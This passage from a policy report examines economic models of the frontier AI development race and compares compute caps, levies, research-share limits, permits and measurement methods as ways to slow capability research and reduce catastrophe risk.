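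These figures are all assumptions, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half of what is at stake, and that developers discount the future by 3 percent a year. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share and fits the contest sensitivity to it. The fit shows that discounting and the hazard externality alone can't explain such a high share, but it doesn't show that real developers have one. No contest sensitivity reproduces the 50 percent share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the catastrophe probability is below about 12 percent.

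### One careful developer and one more rival

When only one of Gan's developers adopts the 0.06 percent share, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the one the common rule achieves. The developer that adopts the share removes its own third of the hazard, but the other two still race each other. If those two hadn't slowed, the probability would have been 61 percent (own calculation).

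In Gan's model, when one developer holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to the business each developer keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is small. The main calibration is exactly at the boundary between these two cases, where holding back slightly has no effect on rivals' speed.

If total hazard for a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers, adding developers makes each put more of its compute into capability research. With two developers, each puts in 11 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, each puts in the maximum of 95 percent and the probability is 81 percent. The share rises because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from and accounts for a smaller part of the total hazard. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, research shares can fall as developers join,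 but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

This makes entry more serious than in the previous section, where a hard cap on spending let in two more developers, whose only effect was to offset part of the reduction in compute. In Gan's model, the extra developers would also push every developer to use more of its compute for capability research (own inference).

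### Why a dollar cap may not slow research

Gan's common rule limits the share of compute that developers use for capability research. Under a limit on total spending, developers can still move compute from customers to research. If a cap cut every developer's compute by 47 percent, Gan's racing developers would raise their research share from 50 to 95 percent and do as much capability research as before (own derivation). The takeoff period would still last 18 months, and the whole cut would come from the compute that serves customers.

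That result is extreme because serving customers earns nothing in this model. Real developers would lose revenue by moving compute away from customers, and they may also have less compute to move. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If 5 percent goes to safety and the other 68 percent to capability research, the developer could offset a cut of at most 28 percent (own calculation).

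A limit on the research share avoids this problem. Larsen and Dean propose 15 percent. In Gan's model, that would lengthen takeoff to about 25 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe to about 58 percent (own calculation, interpolating between Gan's results).

### A levy that would match the common rule

Gan doesn't model a levy, but the racing condition determines how large one would have to be. Suppose the regulator charges developers for each percentage point of compute that they use for capability research. Under the common rule, a developer that arrived a month before the others would gain 0.25 percent of its expected payoff from finishing sooner and 2.5 percent from better odds, and lose less than 0.1 percent from the extra hazard. The levy has to cancel this gain, so it must cost the developer

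(N − 1)(δ + κπ)/N,

or about 2.7 percent of its expected payoff, for every month it saves (own derivation).

The table gives this in dollars, using an invented value of $100bn for each developer's average stake if there is no catastrophe. The middle row shows a levy that matches the best common rule with a delay of no more than 12 months.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability | Charge per percentage point of research | Levy paid by each developer | Each developer's expected payoff |
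|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 0 | 0 | $24bn |
| Levy for a 12-month delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% | $0.6bn | $4.6bn | $45bn |
| Levy matching the common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | $300bn | $18bn | $61bn |

(Research shares, periods and probabilities from Gan. Charges, payments and payoffs are own calculations, and payoffs are after the levy.)

Developers are better off even after paying the levy, because they are much more likely to survive. In the contests without catastrophe risk, a flat levy left their profits unchanged. But the rate that matches the full common rule amounts to a ban. At that rate, capability research has almost stopped, and a little more of it would save so much time that only an enormous charge could deter it. The rate for a 12-month delay is far lower and more like an ordinary levy.

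The right rate also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, the levy that matches the common rule would take about 4 percent of each developer's expected pre-levy payoff, compared with 23 percent in the main case (own calculation).

### How the price of compute affects safety

Safety spending is constant in Gan's main model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers choose it. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, where

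performance = B × (performance compute)^β.

The odds that it causes no disaster are

safety = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ.

The constants A and B measure productivity. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and β plays the same role as the Tullock exponent r. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If a disaster occurs at any developer, the winner loses the prize.

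Jensen and colleagues solve the model numerically and find that, when developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. If the developers halve both uses of compute, they do less safety research but also build less dangerous systems. The second effect is larger when θ is greater than α/β.

A levy on all compute almost always cuts safety spending in this model, even when it makes disaster less likely. If a disaster costs a developer only its chance of the prize, its outlay on safety compute, levy included, is

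α × (chance that nobody causes a disaster) × (chance that it causes one) × (its expected winnings if there is no disaster).

The levy rate does not appear in this expression, and the probabilities change only a little, so total spending on safety, including the levy, stays about the same. Under a 100 percent levy, that spending buys roughly half as much safety compute (own derivation).

For two identical developers, a levy on all compute makes disaster less likely only if θ > α/β, but a levy that exempts safety compute and covers only performance compute does so whenever θ > 0. At any given rate, the levy with the exemption is also safer (own derivation). Suppose the prize is $100bn, each developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster before any levy, and α and β are both 0.5. A levy on all compute then makes disaster less likely only if θ > 1.

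| | Safety compute, each | Performance compute, each | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **θ = 0.5** | | | |
| No levy | $2.0bn | $9.1bn | 19.0% |
| 100% levy on all compute | $1.1bn | $4.4bn | 21.1% |
| 100% levy, safety exempt | $1.9bn | $4.7bn | 17.1% |
| **θ = 1.5** | | | |
| No levy | $2.0bn | $7.1bn | 19.0% |
| 100% levy on all compute | $0.9bn | $3.7bn | 17.5% |
| 100% levy, safety exempt | $1.6bn | $4.1bn | 14.7% |

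(Own calculations from the model of Jensen and colleagues. Compute is valued before the levy.)

Safety compute falls slightly even with the exemption. Less capable systems are easier to make safe, so another dollar of safety research prevents less harm.

A hard cap has the same effects as a levy. When θ is 0.5, if the cap limits each developer's total compute to $5.5bn, each developer divides that sum exactly as it does under the levy on all compute, and the chance of disaster rises to 21.1 percent. If the cap limits only performance compute, to $4.7bn, the result is the same as under the levy with the exemption. A graduated levy also has the same effect as a flat one if the rate on the last dollar is the same. Which compute the policy covers matters more for safety than whether it is a cap or a levy (own derivation).

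An exemption gives developers a reason to label capability research as safety research. The two are hard to tell apart, and Gan notes in the paper on frontier compute allocation that real safety research can also make models more capable. So the exemption is worth less than the table suggests.

Jensen and colleagues also study different prices for different developers. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the regulator wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. Smaller subsidies can make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. A levy that exempted one developer would probably work similarly (own inference), so giving a careful developer a small advantage could increase the risk.

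### Requiring or funding more safety research

A regulator could instead require developers to do more safety research. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, the most the requirement allows. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model developers still have a reason to race.

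Levy revenue could pay for safety research by others. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no weight. In the example above, the levy with the exemption raises more than $8bn in total, over twice what the two developers spend on safety.

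Developers would offset some of the benefit of public research that makes safety compute more productive. In the example, a 10 percent productivity gain would improve the odds that a developer causes no disaster by only 5 to 7 percent (own calculation). Developers also offset some of the benefit in Gan's model. They race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels roughly 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

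### When less compute makes AI more dangerous

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also have developers divide resources between speed and safety, but each developer's resources are limited. The prize goes to the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, splitting the industry's resources among more developers shifts resources from safety to speed and makes catastrophe from AGI more likely.

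Giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of developers. Below a critical number, developers expect to gain from AGI, and above it they expect to lose but race anyway, because a catastrophe would hit them just as hard if they dropped out. The effect of extra resources on risk reverses at the same number. According to a summary by the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), more resources can improve safety when there are few developers, because they then have enough for safety research as well as capability research.

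In this model, a cap or levy on all compute would therefore delay AGI, but with few developers it could make AGI more dangerous when it arrived. With many developers, it would both delay AGI and reduce the danger (own inference). In the UChicago Harris summary, Dziuda advises limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A hard cap does nearly the opposite, because it limits each developer's resources and makes it easier for others to join.

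Less compute can also be worse in Jensen and colleagues' model, but for a different reason, which depends on θ rather than on the number of developers. In both models, the harm comes from restricting compute that developers would have used for safety. Exempting safety compute should help in both, although the resources in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model include more than compute (own inference).

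### When developers would slow down by themselves

Shared risk can also make restraint possible without a cap or levy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two developers that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety advances at a steady rate, slower than the developers' top speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the leader's capability gets ahead of safety. The developers can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing together no faster than safety does.

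Suppose safety advances at half the developers' top speed. A developer's profit grows at rate 2 with its own capability and shrinks at rate 1 with its rival's, and the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, racing is not an equilibrium, because even a developer whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while. These cut-offs are calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's theorem.

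A regulator could achieve the most with the least enforcement in the middle range. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 16 percent more to each developer than racing, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race. A hard cap on speed could move both to pacing, and neither would then want to exceed it. At a hazard below 0.5, the regulator would have to enforce the cap against developers that always wanted to break it (own inference).

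A levy works by making capability less profitable. At a hazard of 0.9, racing stops being an equilibrium if the levy cuts the rate at which a developer's profit grows with its own capability from 2 to less than 1.8. Spending the revenue on safety research could have the same effect. If safety advanced at 60 percent of top speed instead of 50 percent, racing would stop being an equilibrium at any hazard above 0.8 (own calculation).

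Secrecy makes pacing harder because, if developers see each other's models only after release, one can build a lead before the other reacts. In the middle range, pacing then lasts only if that delay is short enough. A cap or levy that required frequent reports of compute use might help even at a modest rate, provided the regulator published the reports (own inference).

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that a developer that stops can't start again, and that only further development creates risk. If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the proportional gain in profit from advancing while the rival's technology stays frozen no longer exceeds the hazard. The leader always develops its technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

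Suppose each extra month of development raises a developer's profit by 10 percent, whatever its rival has done, and the monthly hazard of disaster starts at zero and rises by 1 percentage point each month. Development stops after 10 months, with a 39 percent cumulative chance of disaster. A charge that reduced the monthly gain to 8 percent would stop development after 8 months and lower that chance to 27 percent. A cap at 8 months would do the same without charging developers (own calculation).

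This result depends on trust as well as on quick detection. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where each developer suspects that its rival will never stop, and learns of a stop only after a delay. If the developers trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because each developer may prefer to wait until it has seen the other stop. A hard cap would remove the need for trust if both developers expected the regulator to enforce it. A levy would do so only if it were high enough to make each developer want to stop even if its rival carried on (own inference).

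## What to cap or tax, and how to measure it

Contest models measure compute in dollars and assume that everyone can see the total. A real law needs a quantity that an inspector or tax office can count and that stays meaningful as chips and algorithms improve. The main candidates are the dollars a developer spends, the chips it has installed, the operations those chips perform, and the share of its compute that goes to capability research.

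Compute is easier to check than most things that go into an AI model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure it in operations per second, memory or connections between devices, and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. Counting it consistently is harder, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, warns that technical ambiguities create loopholes. The paper proposes seven principles for accounting standards, partly to avoid discouraging developers from reducing risk, which a levy that also covered safety research might do.

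### Dollars, chips and operations

Company accounts already record what a developer pays for compute, and tax offices know how to audit them. But a percentage levy has to be applied to a price, and a company that uses its own data centres doesn't pay a purchase price for the compute. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on purchases of data-centre compute would give large companies a reason to build their own data centres. To cover those too, they suggest a charge per unit, such as an hour of server time. A tax office could instead base the levy on what the company paid for its chips and buildings, but it would have to decide how to spread that cost over several years.

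Installed chips are physical objects that a regulator can trace. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) suggests a central registry and technology that verifies where each chip is. A plain count of chips soon becomes misleading because five of Nvidia's H100 chips have about the same capacity as 16 of the older A100s. A developer limited to 16 chips could more than triple its capacity by replacing A100s with H100s. Regulators can avoid this by limiting total operations per second or by counting chips in "H100-equivalents". Either measure shows how much computing a developer's chips can do, but not whether the developer uses them for research, for customers or not at all.

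Operations are the calculations that chips perform. Data-centre operators can record them, and Irwin and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies already collect data on how much compute their customers use and whether they use it to train or run models. The number of operations doesn't depend on chip prices or on whether the machines are rented or owned.

The regulator still has to choose which operations to count. A limit on single training runs misses most of a developer's research compute, because the final run uses only about 10 percent of it, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*. A limit on all operations also covers those used to serve customers. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI performs roughly 10²⁷ operations a year to answer prompts, about as many as it takes to train a state-of-the-art model.

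### How the limits loosen

As algorithms improve, compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. A limit set as a share of a developer's compute loosens even faster than a fixed limit, because it grows with the developer's total. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power devoted to frontier models doubles every six months.

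| Limit that stays fixed | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly tightening needed to stop the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3 times | 67% |
| Dollars | 3.9 times | 74% |
| Share of compute used for capability research | 12 times | 92% |

(Own calculations, assuming that past rates continue under the limit. Effective compute is the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms.)

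A flat levy also becomes less restrictive over time. A 100 percent levy halves compute spending, which delays developers by however long effective compute takes to double. That is about six months if spending is otherwise steady, or about four months (own calculation) if spending also doubles every year. The delay happens once, and the regulator would have to keep raising the rate to lengthen it.

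A fixed charge per operation becomes heavier over time because operations get cheaper. A charge that adds 50 percent to the price today would add about 110 percent in three years (own calculation).

### Limits on capability research

*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, sets out four options for the US government, none of which relies on a dollar limit.

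The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making developers use all their compute to serve customers. To let training continue, the government could instead require developers to use at least, say, 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving up to 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would check that developers published nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so that it gave them little advantage over rivals. They wouldn't have to decide whether the research was genuine. The government would measure models' capabilities and adjust the percentages accordingly.

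As an alternative to minimum shares, the government could restrict which models developers use to automate their research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The remaining option is to limit risk itself, with independent assessors estimating how dangerous each developer's work is. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best regime if governments can run it well, and give a limit of 1 percent existential risk per month as an example. A developer that stayed at that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11 percent (own calculation).

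When Larsen and Dean proposed a 15 percent cap on capability research in November 2026, they also detailed how to measure it. Each company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. Research that improves both safety and capability would count as capability research. The company would publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. An independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean think that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

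In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent for customers, and leaves 7 percent idle. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, by a year. A simple calculation for this report gives a similar figure. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent divides research compute by 4.3, and if total compute doubles every six months, research compute returns to its old level after about 12.5 months. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

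A share cap also gives developers a reason to buy more compute. To do another $1 of capability research under a 15 percent cap, a developer has to buy $6.67 of compute and use the other $5.67 for something else, such as serving customers. If serving customers earns back 90 cents on the dollar, the developer loses 57 cents, so the cap works like a 57 percent levy on research. If it breaks even, the cap costs the developer nothing as long as the developer can buy enough chips (own derivation). Serving more customers would probably lower prices, making the cap more costly.

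The US think tank IFP also describes pacing as moving compute and talent away from dangerous activities. In its version, a slowdown would begin only once automated AI research passed a threshold the government had set in advance. IFP contrasts this with a ban on new data centres, which would slow research but also deprive everyone else of compute.

### Permits for new hardware

In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends under the name Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Growiec and colleagues, countries in the scenario cap their total production of computing hardware and robots, auction permits that companies can trade, and use the revenue to pay for a "Citizen's Dividend". A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox says the permits limit growth to one doubling a year, so the limit rises over time.

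Growiec and colleagues think such permits would be harder to evade than a tax on existing hardware, because companies must buy them before they build. The system depends on covering all the hardware that matters. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that if consumer hardware production looked likely to roughly double, Plan A might require permits for consumer chips too, or a redesign that prevents people from using them to train AI.

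Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan pauses software progress while huge amounts of compute build up. The extra compute could help researchers make AI safer, but it would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement collapsed. A cap on compute has the opposite problem. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* warns that algorithms and chip designs keep improving under a cap, so capabilities may jump when the government lifts it. The larger the potential jump, the more a developer or country gains by breaking the rules.

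### Limits on capability or speed

Two industry proposals from November 2026 don't count compute. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross common limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He didn't say where the first limit should be.

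A capability limit doesn't loosen when algorithms improve, because a more efficient developer reaches it with less compute. But perplexity can also become a less reliable measure of capability. Training that teaches a model to solve problems or use tools can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The regulator or auditor also needs to test the models, including those a developer uses only internally.

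Dario Amodei's outline for legislation would limit the speed of AI development. Common Dreams reported that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told reporters that the waiting periods were too short and that progress could still accelerate dramatically.

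Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar go further in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The Straits Times expects Democratic gains in the midterm elections to renew the debate over regulation, but President Trump has opposed broad restrictions.

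### Levies to slow the frontier and levies to raise money

Few of the tax proposals under discussion aim to slow frontier research. The clearest example of one that does is the progressive tax beneath a hard cap in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*. The paper also recommends a separate cap on individual training runs, in case a developer evades the other limits. To slow job losses, it recommends a different tax on the use of highly capable models.

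Most American proposals focus mainly on raising revenue or addressing local costs. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity. Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would require technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers and infrastructure. A one-time tax on stock doesn't raise the price of an additional chip, so in the contest model it wouldn't change compute spending (own inference).

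Electricity is easy to meter, but an electricity tax would have to be very high to affect the race. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 running at full power all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling, so the tax would be about $320 a year on a chip that costs $30,000 (own calculation).

Irwin and colleagues compare tokens and operations as tax bases. If a developer halves the operations a model needs to write 1,000 tokens, it owes half as much under a tax on operations but the same amount under a tax on tokens. They argue that tokens therefore track the economic value of AI more closely. But Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to lose its power to reduce inequality in the long run, as income shifts from AI software to the hardware it runs on.

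The main weakness of a token tax as a way to slow the frontier is that it misses training and research. It could still have an indirect effect by making the lead less profitable, since compute spending falls in proportion when every developer's prize shrinks. A levy on operations taxes research directly, but it also rewards developers for finding more efficient algorithms. Bornstein and Bedi designed their permits to encourage efficiency, but it is a drawback for a regulator who wants slower progress, because more efficient algorithms let a developer do more research with each operation.

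Economists often object to taxing an input such as compute, because the tax changes how companies produce things as well as how much they produce. Suppose a company can do a job with $1 of compute or $1.40 of labour. A 50 percent levy raises the cost of compute to $1.50, so the company switches to labour. The job now uses 40 cents more of society's resources, and the treasury collects nothing (own example). This is why Irwin and colleagues exempt intermediate uses from their token tax, following work by the economists Korinek and Lockwood.

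*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* answers the economists' objection with the standard reply that a corrective tax is supposed to distort the market. This justifies a levy only on the compute that causes the harm. A levy on all compute would also push a hospital or a weather service towards costlier methods without slowing frontier AI development. The objection still applies to a government that taxes compute only to raise revenue, because it isn't trying to correct a harm.

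### Proving compliance

To enforce a cap, a regulator needs proof that a developer stayed under it. If a developer's chips couldn't perform the permitted number of operations even at full speed, the regulator doesn't need to check how they were used. A levy, by contrast, requires an accurate total from every developer that owes it. Suppose measurements of compute spending can be 6 percent too low. Under a $10bn cap, the error matters only when a developer's measured spending is above about $9.4bn. Under a 100 percent levy, the treasury could lose $600m from a developer that spends $10bn, and proportionally less from smaller ones (own calculation).

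Errors are easier to correct under a levy than under a cap. If an audit finds unreported compute a year later, the tax office can collect what the developer owes, with interest, but a regulator can't undo a training run. A cap meant to prevent a catastrophe therefore needs measurements quick enough to stop a developer in time. Barnett suggests an operations budget that resets at regular intervals, with either centrally allocated cloud computing or chips that count their own operations and enforce the limit.

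The share cap is the hardest to check, because the auditor needs to know both how much compute a developer has and what each job is for. A cap of zero on capability research would be easier to verify than a cap of 15 percent, since any training run would break the rule.

Governments already have tax offices, auditors and courts for collecting levies, and Faivre and Cen argue that they could set up an AI tax faster than a new system of oversight. A levy also has a political advantage in the United States, where Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, while most other laws need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. The technology for checking compute still needs work, whichever policy a government chooses. IFP wants the US government and industry to develop it together and to build a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify.

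### Relocation and rivals abroad

A developer can avoid a national levy by moving its computing to a country without one. A token tax is harder to avoid this way because it applies where the customer is. Training has no customer when it happens, so frontier research can't be taxed this way. A large country could instead charge developers for compute they use anywhere in the world as a condition of selling to its residents (own inference). This would work only if developers valued access to its market more than avoiding the levy, and if foreign data centres supplied reliable figures on compute use.

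Emissions schemes often give companies free permits to discourage them from moving elsewhere. Bornstein and Bedi describe a common method that gives each company permits in proportion to its output, using an efficiency benchmark. This weakens the reason to move, but a company that expands gets more permits. For frontier compute, this method would encourage efficiency without limiting total compute.

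Rivals that were abroad from the start are a different problem. Suppose that two of the three equally strong developers in the earlier lottery example, which had a $90bn prize, are in the regulating country and the third is abroad.

| Policy | Each domestic developer's compute spending | Foreign developer's compute spending | Total | Foreign developer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.0bn | $20.0bn | $60.0bn | 0.33 |
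| $10bn cap on domestic developers | $10.0bn | $22.4bn | $42.4bn | 0.53 |
| 100% levy on domestic developers | $7.2bn | $21.6bn | $36.0bn | 0.60 |
| Either policy on all three | $10.0bn | $10.0bn | $30.0bn | 0.33 |

(Own calculations.)

The foreign developer offsets little of the reduction in compute, but it becomes the favourite. The levy helps it more than the cap does, because the domestic developers cut back further when they compete against a rival that pays half as much for compute.

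These figures leave out the spread of knowledge between countries. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. The foreign developer may also be unable to buy as many chips as it wants, and IFP recommends tighter export controls to give the United States more time to manage the risks.

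### Substitution into talent and algorithms

A developer that can't buy more compute may hire more researchers. Suppose that each of the three developers spends $20bn on research, $15bn of it on compute and $5bn on staff. Suppose also that one percent more compute raises research output by 0.75 percent, and one percent more staff raises it by 0.25 percent. If a cap or levy on all three halves their compute, each still spends $5bn on staff and its output falls by 41 percent instead of 50. If staff could replace compute more easily than this, developers would spend more on staff and output would fall less (own calculation). Some of the extra money would probably go into higher salaries, because top researchers are scarce. As AI systems take over more research, hiring people becomes a less effective way around the policy, because those systems need compute too.

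The other substitute is a better algorithm. Bornstein and Bedi cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited access to the best chips because of American export controls. It adopted techniques that reduce the computation and memory a model needs, and matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. They see the controls as an incentive for efficiency, though DeepSeek might have developed the same methods anyway.

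Barnett studied more systematically how much compute algorithmic progress needs. He listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each one, he estimated from the original paper the total operations in the experiments and the capacity of the hardware. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, often because they just did the same mathematics faster, but some of these required many chips for testing.

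Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on total operations or a cap on hardware capacity. Even capping operations at the number used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would capping hardware at the capacity of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

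A $10bn spending cap would pay for about 330,000 H100s at $30,000 each, far more than any of these innovations needed (own calculation). However, among experiments that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, still far fewer than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

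The study may understate how much caps would slow research, because published papers leave out failed experiments and often later full-scale tests. It also excludes leading companies' unpublished methods and improvements made after initial training. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, so Barnett thinks his estimates overstate the effect of a given cap. The study counts every innovation equally. If the half that a cap ruled out included the most valuable ones, progress would slow by more than half.

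The study also tests each innovation separately, while a developer runs many experiments to find one that works. Barnett gives 10²¹ operations a month as an example of a cap. That would be enough to repeat all the transformer experiments 25 times, but not 100 times (own calculation). In the research-tournament version of the contest, a developer with half the compute tries half as many ideas if r = 1, even though it has enough compute to try any one of them. A cap could therefore slow algorithmic progress without preventing any single discovery, and counting which discoveries fit under the cap can't measure the slowdown.
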